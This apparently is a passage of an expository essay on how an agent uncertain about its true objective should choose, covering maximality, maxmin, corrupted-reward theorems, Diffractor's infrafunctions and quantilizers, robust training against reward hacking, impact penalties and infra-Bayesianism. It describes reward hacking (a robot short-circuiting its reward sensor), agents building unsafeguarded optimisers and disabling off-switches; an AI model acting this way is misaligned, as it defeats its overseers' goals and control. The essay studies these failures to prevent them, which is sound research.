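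This is a numerical example of the paralysis objection. The rule was supposed to let doubt influence the decision, but it excludes no action even when the agent's credence that the true objective is missing from the list is only 2/7.

The results so far depend on the scale from 0 to 1. If the missing objective can instead go down to −99, maxmin subtracts 99ε from every score and ranks the actions as before, but maximality now stops rejecting B at ε of about 0.002 and C at about 0.004. If utilities have no lower bound, then at any ε above zero, even one in a million, every action has a lower expectation of minus infinity and maxmin can no longer rank them. The Hurwicz rule fails in the same way if α is above zero and utilities still have an upper bound. Each action's largest regret is also infinite, and maximality permits every action. An agent that cannot defend a bound on how much the missing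 objective might have at stake therefore loses even the uninformative ranking that maxmin provides.

### A limit on any policy

Results about learning from unreliable rewards show that, if the ignorance is complete, neither a cleverer rule nor a policy that learns as it goes would avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knew the true reward function from the start.

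"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem under strong assumptions. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the agent's hypotheses include every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. The theorem shows that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs any true reward function R with a reversed one, 1 − R, and a matching corruption function that produces exactly the same observations. A policy can respond only to what it observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two worlds sum to 1 at each step. If the best policy would earn a total of 90 over 100 steps and the worst would earn 10, the best total in the reversed world is also 90. A policy that earns 70 in the first world earns 30 in the second, so its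 regrets are 20 and 60. Any other policy's two regrets also sum to 80, so the larger is at least 40, which is half the worst policy's regret of 80. In the robot's case, the reward for standing in the shower may be false and the reward for baking cakes real, or the other way round, and the robot cannot find out which by doing either.

Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, because observed reward need not have any connection to true reward if every kind of corruption is allowed. They take the theorem as a reason to specify that connection. All their positive results assume limits on corruption, such as a set of states that the designers have made safe and a maximum number of corrupt states elsewhere. Even with such limits, some Bayesian agents that try to correct for corruption come close to the maximum regret.

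*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends the result to an agent that learns its goal by watching a person. The paper models the person as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns what she wants into what she does. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, such as one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. So even an agent that could predict everything she does could not rule out any goal, and the bound of Everitt and colleagues would apply to it.

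The main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that a preference for simple explanations is not enough for the agent to identify a person's goal from her behavior. Someone who pursues her goal with ordinary human competence behaves identically to someone who has the opposite goal and is incompetent in exactly the opposite way, and a program that describes one is barely longer than a program that describes the other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply.

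The theorem assumes that every reward function is possible and that nothing favours the inferred one, which corresponds to ε = 1. At ε = 0.3 our agent does much better than the bound, since A's largest regret of 0.16 is little more than a quarter of C's 0.58. It does better because it gives the represented candidates a credence of 0.7. But that credence came from interpreting the person's behaviour through some model of how people act, such as the formula with β in the robot arm example. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the agent had to assume that model, so its advantage over the bound is only as justified as the assumption.

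### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni gives the most detailed recent argument that a catch-all makes options incomparable. He considers an impartial altruist, someone who wants to do good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. She faces what he calls unawareness, meaning that many possible outcomes of her action have never occurred to her and she has only a rough idea of the rest.

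DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value". It takes four steps to calculate:

1. List the hypotheses one can think of, and add the catch-all, which covers every possible world that they leave out.
2. Break each hypothesis into more specific versions. A takeover by a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, for example, might leave humanity nothing, or it might leave humanity 1% of the reachable universe.
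3. Give each version a precise value, but use a set of probability distributions over the versions. One distribution might weight those two outcomes 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Compute an expected value under each distribution, and keep the whole set of results.

If the first outcome in the example is worth 0 and the second 1, the hypothesis has an expected value of 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under the other. DiGiovanni compares strategies by a rule modelled on maximality, and calls two strategies incomparable if neither is better under every distribution and they are not equal under all of them. He rejects averaging the distributions because the weights would be as arbitrary as the single distribution that the set replaced.

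He then argues that the sets will be very wide. An altruist who thinks of a new way her favourite project could backfire should presumably revise her view of the possibilities she has still not thought of. To know by how much, she would need to know how likely she was to think of the new one under each account of what remains. But her interests, friends and reading bias which hypotheses she thinks of, in directions she cannot determine. Dividing the future into exhaustive categories does not solve this, because each category is still too coarse to assign a value to and needs its own catch-all.

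DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems whose goals may be wrong. He guesses that a contribution to such research changes the probability that AI systems disempower humanity and lock in their own values by between −0.02 and +0.01. The probability could increase if, for instance, the research made companies complacent. He says he made the numbers up. They illustrate the structure of the argument, and how persuasive they are depends on whether a reader can justify a narrower range.

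The altruist differs from the agent with a missing objective in being unsure about what will happen rather than what to value. DiGiovanni also does not assume a vacuous set, only a range wide enough for the difference between two strategies to be positive at one end and negative at the other. Such a range is easy to get if the unforeseen consequences could be enormous compared with the foreseen ones, as in the case above where the missing objective went down to −99 and a credence of 0.004 removed the last grounds for rejecting anything. It is much harder to get in everyday decisions, where DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options.

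DiGiovanni (2026) later summarized the argument in *Cluelessness* as three premises. The normative premise is that an impartial preference for one action requires some reason to expect better total consequences from it. The conceptual premise is that if we understand two actions too coarsely, we have no such reason to prefer either. The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse. He concludes that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide a person.

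### Narrowing the range, or changing the rule

Some critics deny that the range is so wide. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think that no reasonable set includes a probability function on which spending to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill underestimate how often such spending could do harm. MacAskill and Nate Soares also hold that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel because we do not know which way they point, which is the "same k for every action" case from the first section. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that the two directions balance exactly, and that each new discovery should disturb the balance anyway. He seems right on that point, and the case for symmetry is no stronger for a missing objective.

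Others say that people who use precise numbers make better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that this assumes the conclusion, because "better" here usually means better on average over some precise distribution of problems. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tries to resolve this dispute by simulating a precise Bayesian alongside imprecise agents. But a simulation also needs a set of problems, so the two sides can still disagree about which problems to include.

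That essay was an entry in a competition that led to *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the Effective Altruism Forum. In another entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West proposes treating unawareness as unfinished calculation. Before he met a new argument, he had all the relevant facts but had not done the computation that combined them. This describes many surprises about consequences rather well. It fits an unrepresentable objective less well, since an agent that calculates for longer with the same candidates still cannot express the goal.

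Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges withheld the largest prize because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is weak evidence about who is right. The two highest-placed essays on choice rules both accept sets of probabilities but question how maximality uses them.

Elliott Thornley points out that randomising can make more comparisons possible. If an option is not the best under any distribution in the set, then, under standard technical conditions, some mixture of other options beats it under every distribution. Gamble 5 on the coin, for example, lost to a mixture of gambles 2 and 3. So even an agent with a very wide set of distributions is justified in preferring some mixture to each such option. Thornley concludes that the agent should avoid those options and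 choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

Finding the bad options is harder than proving that they exist. Thornley proposed testing an action against its close neighbours, since a donation of $5, for example, can hardly be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. He accepted in the later discussion that the test fails, because an action may tie with its neighbours without being worse than any of them. Aldred and Tremlett record that one of the judges had a different worry, that being uniquely best under one distribution is weak support for an action that may look terrible under another.

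Thornley's rule does little to narrow our agent's choice. Once ε exceeds 2/7, each of A, B and C is uniquely best under some function in the vacuous set, so the rule permits all three, as maximality does. Mixtures cannot exclude any of them either.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, wants to replace maximality's yes-or-no verdict with a degree. One formula he suggests measures the strength of the case for one option over another by dividing the distance between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For A against B this is 0.2(1 − ε)/ε, which equals 1 at ε = 1/6, where maximality stops rejecting B, and falls gradually to about 0.47 at ε = 0.3 and 0.2 at ε = 0.5. Under maximality, a single function can overturn a preference that every other function in the set supports, and the formula removes this implausible feature. But the degree is positive at every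 ε below 1, so an agent that acts on it takes A, as it would under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5.

### Is permission the same as paralysis?

Soares and others object that nobody can really treat options as incomparable, because we always have to choose something. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose does not give a person an impartial reason for what she picks. Both points seem correct, and they show that "paralysis" is a misleading word. If maximality permits A, B and C, an agent can take any of them without breaking the rule, but it has no reason, based on its credences and candidate goals, to take one in particular.

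The rule does not favour standing still, although the word also suggests that an agent in this position will do so. Leaving things as they are and asking is action C, and the missing objective may assign a value of 0 to C as easily as to A. Asking becomes permissible at ε = 2/7, but forceful action remains permissible too, so enough doubt to permit asking does not make the agent stop and ask.

This still differs from maxmin, under which an agent that asks a question at ε = 0.5 makes a mistake by its own standard. Maximality permits the same behaviour. The doubt lets other considerations settle the choice, and the result depends on which considerations those are.

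Several natural ways to choose among the permitted actions restore the ranking the agent had before it began to doubt its list, with A first. The agent might apply maxmin or the Hurwicz rule to those actions. It might instead use the single set of numbers it would give if pressed for a best guess, which ranks A first if the agent treats the actions symmetrically. It might also "bracket" the catch-all, setting aside the consequences it is clueless about and deciding on the rest.

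The result is different if the agent has a default. Suppose its designers make C the default and tell it to depart from C only for an action that is better under every function in the set. For ε below 2/7, A meets this condition and the agent takes it. From 2/7 upwards no action does, so the agent leaves things alone and asks. The suspicion that none of its goals is right now changes what the agent does, at a definite threshold and in the direction most people would want. But that direction depends on the designers' choice of default. If they had chosen A, the agent would pursue the inferred goal hard at every value of ε.

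## What must be known about the missing objective for it to guide action?

Some knowledge of the missing objective would give the agent a better reason to change course than its designers' choice of a default action. Suppose the agent knows that the missing objective, whatever it is, values C (leaving things as they are and asking) at 0.5 or more. Its designers might believe this because people have lived with things as they are, so the present state is unlikely to be dreadful by any standard they hold. A and B may still be worth nothing. The lower expectations are then

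L(A) = 0.9(1 − ε)

L(B) = 0.7(1 − ε)

L(C) = 0.5(1 − ε) + 0.5ε = 0.5

A's figure falls as the doubt ε grows, while C's stays constant. The two are equal at ε = 4/9, or about 0.44, and above that maxmin picks C. With a vacuous set, maxmin picked A at every ε below 1.

The choice between A and C depends on their floors only through the difference between them. If C's floor is higher than A's by g, the agent switches from A to C at ε = 0.4/(0.4 + g). When A may be worth −10 and C is worth at least 0.5, g is 10.5 and the threshold drops to about 0.037. When both may be worth −10, g is 0 and the agent prefers A to C at every ε below 1, however severe the possible harm.

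The threshold is therefore very sensitive to A's floor, for which the agent may have little evidence. At ε = 0.1, the agent takes A if that floor is above −3.1 and C if it is lower. Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 divides the threshold by about 12, although nobody has learned anything new about what people want. The figure of −10 also depends on the assumed common unit.

A moderate action can benefit too. If B's floor is 0.4 and A's is 0, maxmin picks A for ε up to 1/3, B for ε between 1/3 and 2/3, and C for ε above 2/3.

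A floor has less effect under other rules. Maximality never rejects A here, because A may still be worth 1 and C only 0.5 under the missing objective. To reject A in favour of C, the agent would have to know that C beats A by some margin under every possible missing objective. A margin of 0.5 would be enough once ε exceeds 4/9. Minimax regret does switch from A to C, but only at ε = 6/11 if the agent cannot randomise and B's floor is 0.

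When each action has its own floor, the function that values A and B at 0 and C at 0.5 reaches all the floors at once. It is the worst case for every choice, so a maxmin agent behaves exactly as if it had added this function to its list with credence ε. This is the earlier remedy of filling in values for M, using the lowest possible values instead of a guess.

### Two descriptions of an infrafunction

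An agent may know roughly how far its inferred goal tends to be from the right one without knowing the lowest value each action could have. The worst case then depends on what the agent does, and no single function can represent the whole set. In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2023) adapts infra-Bayesian mathematics to this situation by swapping the roles of probabilities and utilities.

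An infrafunction can be described in two equivalent ways. The first is as a set of utility functions, where the agent values each lottery over actions at the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. The second is as a concave way of scoring lotteries, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries scores at least as much as the corresponding average of their scores. Diffractor's theorem matches each concave scoring that meets a mild continuity condition with exactly one set that is closed and convex and includes every continuous function that is nowhere below one of its members. Including those functions does not change the value of any lottery, since they cannot lower the minimum.

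The proof is in the companion post *Infrafunctions Proofs*. One direction holds because expected utility under any one utility function is linear in the lottery's probabilities, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. For the other direction, Diffractor takes a concave scoring and collects every utility function under which each lottery's expected utility is at least its score. A separation theorem, like the one in Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof, then ensures that for any lottery, the collection contains utility functions that bring its expected utility arbitrarily close to its score.

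A concave scoring rule need not look pessimistic. Suppose one goal gives the first of two actions a value of 1 and the second 0, and another goal does the reverse. An agent that takes the first action with probability x could score this lottery by the geometric mean of its expected values under the two goals, √(x(1 − x)), which is highest at x = ½. Diffractor proves that geometric means of this kind are infrafunctions but leaves open which functions are in the set. In this example, the functions follow from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For each positive number c, the set contains a function that gives the first action c/2 and the second 1/(2c), and the lowest of these functions' expected values is √(x(1 − x)).

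One commenter on the post prefers to see concavity as a capacity for compromise between goals, not as a guarantee against the worst case. Geometric averaging is also practical when goals lack a common unit, because doubling one goal's numbers doesn't change which lottery scores highest. But it requires a list of goals and a zero point for each, so it doesn't help with the catch-all.

Diffractor is mainly interested in randomisation. With a single utility function, a lottery is optimal only if every action it might select is also optimal. An agent that sometimes deliberately takes a worse action therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to stop doing so. Under a concave scoring, a mixture can be strictly better than each of its components, so the agent has a reason to randomise. Whether it still has that reason after learning something depends on how it updates the infrafunction.

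### The ball theorem

Let U be the utility that the agent can see, V the true utility, and ν a reference distribution over actions. The reference might be what a person would do in the agent's place. The agent believes that U and V are within a distance δ of each other:

(Σ ν(a)·|U(a) − V(a)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ δ

This is a ball around U in what mathematicians call an L^p norm. The number p, which can be anything from 1 upwards, determines how heavily large errors count. The agent has no other beliefs about V. Diffractor's second theorem gives the score of a lottery μ when the agent considers the worst V in the ball:

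score(μ) = E_μ(U) − δ·‖μ/ν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ratio μ/ν measures how many times more often the agent takes an action than the reference does, and ‖ ‖_q is the norm of that ratio under ν. The more the agent concentrates on a few actions, the larger the penalty. The best lottery is

μ(a) = k·ν(a)·max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1)

for some threshold b and some constant k that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agent thus starts from the reference, drops every action that scores below the threshold, and reweights the rest by how far they exceed it.

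At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so all actions above the threshold keep their relative probabilities. This agent is a quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of the reference. Diffractor credits Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with working out this case earlier.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely reference actions, with visible utilities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and let p be 1 and δ be 0.02. The average error is then at most 0.02, so the errors sum to at most 2, but they can be divided among the actions in any way. If the agent takes the action with the highest visible utility, the whole error may be on that action, and its true utility may be −1 instead of 1. If the agent picks at random from the top 20, the same error lowers its expected utility by at most 2/20, or 0.1.

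| Actions sampled | Average visible utility | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best one | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| the top 10 | 0.955 | 0.20 | 0.755 |
| the top 20 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 0.805 |
| the top 50 | 0.755 | 0.04 | 0.715 |
| all 100 | 0.505 | 0.02 | 0.485 |

No lottery guarantees more than 0.805, because a total error of 2 is just enough to lower every score above 0.805 to 0.805, taking 0.195 off the best action's score, 0.185 off the next and so on. If V is the resulting function, no action or lottery is worth more than 0.805.

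Doubt now has a graded effect on behaviour. At δ = 0.005 the agent samples from the top 10, at 0.08 it samples from the top 40, and at 0.5 or above it imitates the reference.

At p = 2 the limit applies to the root mean square error, which leaves less room for one very large error. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. With δ still at 0.02, the threshold is about 0.90, so the agent takes the action scored 1.00 about twice as often as the one scored 0.95, and guarantees itself about 0.90.

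At p = ∞, no single error exceeds δ, so every lottery over the reference actions loses at most 0.02. The agent picks the best action and guarantees 0.98. As with the vacuous set, uncertainty lowers the worst-case value of every lottery by the same amount, so it doesn't change the agent's choice. The same δ can therefore produce a cautious sampler or a maximiser, depending on p, so an agent needs evidence about the pattern of its errors as well as their size.

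The penalty term comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the expected loss by the size of the error multiplied by the norm of μ/ν. Diffractor also constructs an error that reaches the bound. Diffractor derives the formula for the best lottery by checking that moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve it, and describes this part as proved only to "a physics level of rigor".

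The theorem also applies to A, B and C. Suppose people in the agent's position take A 5% of the time, B 15% and C 80%. With p = 1, the agent takes A if δ is below 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.05 it mixes A and B in the ratio one to three, and above 0.05 it copies the people and mostly asks. To translate these thresholds into credences, suppose the missing objective differs from U by at most 0.4 on average under the reference. An agent with credence ε in the catch-all has δ = 0.4ε, so it starts to copy the people when ε exceeds 0.125.

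The agent chooses C more often here because people usually choose it, not because the agent knows a lower bound on its value. If people in that position usually took A, growing doubt would leave the agent taking A most of the time. The reference distribution thus determines what the agent does when in doubt, as the default action did under maximality, although the distribution draws on more information.

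### Where would the bound come from?

One commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* objects that the distance bound hides most of the difficulty. The commenter is worried about a plan in which the agent builds a second optimiser that lacks the agent's safeguards. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already fairly safe from such a plan, because the bound requires any harmful plan that looks good to have a very low probability under the reference.

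The hundred-action example shows how much the bound assumes. An action that looks worth 1 but is really worth −10 has an error of 11. If the average error is at most 0.02, all such actions together can have a reference probability of at most 0.02/11, or about 0.18%. Sampling from the top fifth multiplies this by at most five, so the agent takes one of them less than 1% of the time. This safety depends on assuming that catastrophes are rare in the reference distribution, which requires substantial knowledge of an objective that nobody can express.

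An agent that gets the bound wrong loses the guarantee. Suppose the average error is 0.1 but the agent thinks it is 0.02. It then samples from the top 20, which is worth only 0.405 in the worst case. With the right figure, it would sample from the top 45 and guarantee about 0.558.

The same commenter argues that a tight bound may be hard to get because a simple reference distribution over whole policies doesn't clearly separate policies that build optimisers from the others. Policies that build optimisers may then make up most of the probability near the top of the ranking. The commenter proposes drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and allowing for a much worse worst case whenever the agent would cross one. An agent could learn simple boundaries from few examples. The commenter accepts the drawback that an agent judging whole histories this way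 also has an incentive to stop people from crossing the boundaries.

Another commenter imagines a narrower reference, such as the behaviour of an agent already known to be acceptably safe, or of people working through a particular interface. The first commenter asks how anyone could know that the reference agent was safe without running it many times, which would sample its most dangerous behaviour. A reference that contains only approved behaviour would also limit what the agent can do. The second commenter concedes that in practice one would have only a trained approximation of human behaviour, and that a person might decide to create a successor agent. Both end up uneasy about simply assuming the bound.

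A commenter also suggests guarding against the worst 10% of possible utility functions instead of the single worst one. This would reduce the influence of a few extreme functions, but it requires a probability distribution over utility functions, which an agent under Knightian uncertainty does not have.

The objection seems right about where the difficulty lies, but the theorem is still useful because it identifies a quantity that somebody could try to measure. Estimating an average error requires people's ratings of a sample of reference actions, not a formula for what the raters want. So in principle, evidence could support δ even when the agent's language cannot express V. But the ratings might be mistaken, and a sample can easily miss rare disasters. If actions worth −10 have a combined probability of 0.18%, a sample of 300 will more often than not contain none of them.

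Work on language models comes close to this approach. A reward model is a learned function that scores a model's responses, and best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the reward model's error as its mean squared distance from the true reward on responses from the original language model. A bound on this error defines the p = 2 ball, with the language model as the reference distribution. The paper's algorithm keeps a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, which is the reweighting that Diffractor's theorem gives for p = 2.

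Huang and colleagues prove that, for large N, the shortfall of best-of-N can grow in proportion to √N times the error. As N rises, best-of-N comes closer to always choosing the top-scored response, where an error does the most damage. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N improved and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the new algorithm levelled off. The new algorithm's guarantee also holds at any larger N, but the designer still has to set a caution parameter whose best value depends on the unknown error.

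Huang and colleagues also give a limit that no algorithm can do better than, which depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, a measure of how much of the good behaviour the original model already produces. For example, suppose a better policy is spread evenly over 4% of the model's responses and the root mean square error is 0.1. For any algorithm, there is a case with at most this error and at least this coverage in which the algorithm falls at least 0.125 short of a better policy. Researchers can compare the reward model with the truth on mathematics problems, because the answers can be checked, but for a goal that nobody can state they have only human judgement of samples.

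### Training against the worst reward

Other researchers choose a set of possible reward functions and train a policy to do well under the worst case in that set. How useful this is for an objective the agent cannot represent depends on how they define the set.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, train language models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Their method, POWER, maximises a policy's reward under the least favourable reward function that fits these preferences reasonably well. They prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true reward belongs to the class of functions under consideration, an assumption called realizability. The method therefore protects against choosing the wrong function from that class, but it does not protect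 an agent with a catch-all, which doubts realizability, if the class omits the true reward.

A negative result in the same paper applies more widely. Many training methods keep the new policy close to the initial one as a safeguard. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible responses in which a single unlucky comparison makes a poor response look good. In this case, several common methods have at least about a 10% probability of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best policy is not far from the initial one. One of these methods, χPO, has a guarantee, but only if the preference data come from the initial policy. In terms of the ball theorem, the agent has to measure its errors under the distribution it then reweights.

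On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, an extended version of POWER scored up to 13 points higher than direct preference optimisation, a standard training method. This suggests that worst-case training need not make models overcautious. But the benchmark measures general answer quality, so it does not test how the method performs when the class leaves out the true objective.

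Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define their set without a list of candidates. The agent has a proxy reward and assumes only that the true reward has a correlation r with it under a reference policy. Any function with that correlation belongs to the set, including functions that nobody could write down. They solve for the worst member exactly. The guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is

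r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − z²)

Here z is the improvement in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, and χ² measures how far the policy departs from the reference policy. The agent gains from a higher proxy reward in proportion to r and is penalised for moving away from the reference policy.

In the hundred-action example, this formula gives the minimum correlation r at which a strategy is sure to do no worse than the reference. The minimum is about 0.50 for sampling from the top half, 0.72 for sampling from the top 20, and 0.985 for taking the single best action. Using a correlation also avoids part of the problem with units, because the mean and spread of the true reward do not affect which policy is best.

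Liu and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that optimises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference. They test both on a language-model task and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring and tomato watering. Policies from their method generally had better worst-case returns, as one would expect, since it optimises for the worst case.

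Comparing two versions of the method is more informative. In one, the designers assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features they already know. This version did best when the evaluation used only those features. When the evaluation included features absent from training, its advantage shrank, while the version without the assumption lost very little. In the pandemic simulation, for instance, the true reward includes a political cost that the proxy leaves out, much as the robot arm's candidates left out the distance to the table. At least in these simulations, a missing feature hurt performance less when the set didn't rely on the agent's vocabulary.

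The weak point is r, because Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing it. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But a value that makes training go well is not evidence of how closely the proxy follows what people want. The correlation also places no limit on rewards in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

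### Keeping options open

An older approach relies on a different kind of knowledge, about which abilities are useful for many goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent a primary reward and a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary functions, compared with doing nothing:

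adjusted reward = primary reward − λ·(total change in attainable auxiliary value)/(scale)

In attainable utility preservation, an agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. The correct reward does not have to be among them, and the experiments used random ones. The rationale is that breaking a vase or injuring a worker interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

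In a small grid world, an ordinary agent took the short route to its target and pushed a crate into a corner, where the agent could not retrieve it. The agent with the penalty went around the crate. Turner and colleagues point out that five random functions were enough, although one might have expected to need an enormous number before one resembled "avoid side effects". A version of the agent that planned ahead passed all five of their tests, including one in which it had to leave its off-switch working.

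Averaging over unknown objectives cancelled out in the first section, but it helps here because Turner and colleagues expect the designers to correct the reward later. Suppose A leads to one outcome and C keeps two outcomes open, and the missing objective gives each outcome an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Any one outcome is worth 0.5 on average, but an agent that takes C and learns the objective before choosing between the two outcomes can expect 2/3. A maxmin agent with a vacuous set gives C no advantage, because the set includes the function that is 0 everywhere, and under that function A and C are both worth 0.

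The method therefore requires that a correction arrive and that goals depend on the same abilities. The designers must also choose what counts as doing nothing. When Turner and colleagues compared the agent's actions with a world in which it had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. When they used the starting state for comparison, the agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving. The designers must also choose the scale and λ, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as a belief about how wrong the primary reward might be. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

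### Is a bound already a representation?

These methods let the suspicion guide action by adding knowledge about the missing objective. Without any such knowledge, the agent's doubt has no useful effect on what it does. But an agent that has some seems to have begun to represent the objective it supposedly could not represent.

The dilemma has some force when the floors are separate. A maxmin agent that knows only the floors for A, B and C acts on the single function that assigns them 0, 0 and 0.5. That function poorly describes what anybody wants, but it is an ordinary candidate utility function with an ordinary weight.

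The ball and the correlation can guide an agent that cannot express the true objective. An agent can know that its scores are wrong by 0.02 on average without knowing whether any particular action's score is too high or too low. It can't correct the scores, but it knows enough to prefer twenty good actions to the single best. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the bound is still a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than a complete utility function.

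The agent may also doubt the bound. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 that the true utility lies outside the ball, and knows nothing about that case except that utilities run from 0 to 1. Maxmin then multiplies every lottery's guarantee by 0.1, which leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. The agent still samples from the top 20, as it would if it were certain of the bound.

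## How does infra-Bayesianism use hypotheses that describe only part of the world?

Diffractor's work on infrafunctions borrows its mathematics from infra-Bayesianism. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) began publishing that theory in 2020 to explain how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. The original theory deals with a different kind of ignorance, in which the agent knows its goal but lacks a full description of its environment.

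In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy says that an agent has to compute with every hypothesis it considers, so each hypothesis must be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents just as complex, so no such hypothesis can describe the world completely. A perfect model of itself would also lead to a paradox, because an agent that learned what it was about to do could do the opposite.

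If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability, its predictions are guaranteed to converge to what actually happens. Without that assumption, Kosoy says, the known guarantees need other strong conditions, such as the environment settling into a stable statistical pattern. She describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They give this claim probability one because it is true of every hypothesis in their prior.

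A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubts that an agent must be able to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group whose members are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links. Both numbers are very hard to compute for big networks, but a learner can identify the function by asking about ten points that are all linked, since one function returns 10 and the other returns 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is very implausible that anyone could specify a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right about the real world. The learner in the example didn't need to compute the true function, but that function had to be among the hypotheses it started with.

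### Hypotheses with gaps

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from rewards, a hypothesis is normally a complete environment, which gives the probability of every observation after every history. Infra-Bayesianism replaces environments with laws. A law Λ maps each policy π (a full plan of what to do after each history) to a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories.

Kosoy gives the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability 1 to this hypothesis, and the odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. Filan asks why the agent could not average over the set. Kosoy answers that an average is a single distribution, so it assigns specific probabilities to the odd bits, and the agent can only use averages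 that are simple enough to compute.

The agent has a prior over laws, which gives each law a weight ζ(Λ). With R for the total reward, the value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ ζ(Λ) · min E_μ(R) over all μ in Λ(π)

The agent therefore takes the worst case within each law and an ordinary weighted average across laws.

Suppose that in each round the agent can guess the next bit, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, or pass and receive 0.3. It gives weight 0.6 to the law that even-numbered bits are 0 and weight 0.4 to a vacuous law under which anything can happen. For one odd-numbered and one even-numbered bit, the worst-case total rewards are as follows.

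| Policy | Even bits are 0 | Anything can happen | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess both bits | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| guess 0 for the even bit, pass on the odd one | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| pass on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The agent guesses the even bit and passes on the odd one. A maxmin agent with a single credal set containing everything that either law allows would pass on both. The prior therefore lets the agent act on a regularity it is uncertain about. In this example, it does so whenever the law about even bits has a weight above 0.3.

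The ε-contaminated coin is a special case in which a precise distribution has weight 1 − ε and a vacuous law has weight ε. A law under which every policy has the same worst case does not affect which policy is chosen, just as the vacuous set of objectives does not. In the table, the vacuous law affects the choice only because passing earns 0.3 whatever the bits are.

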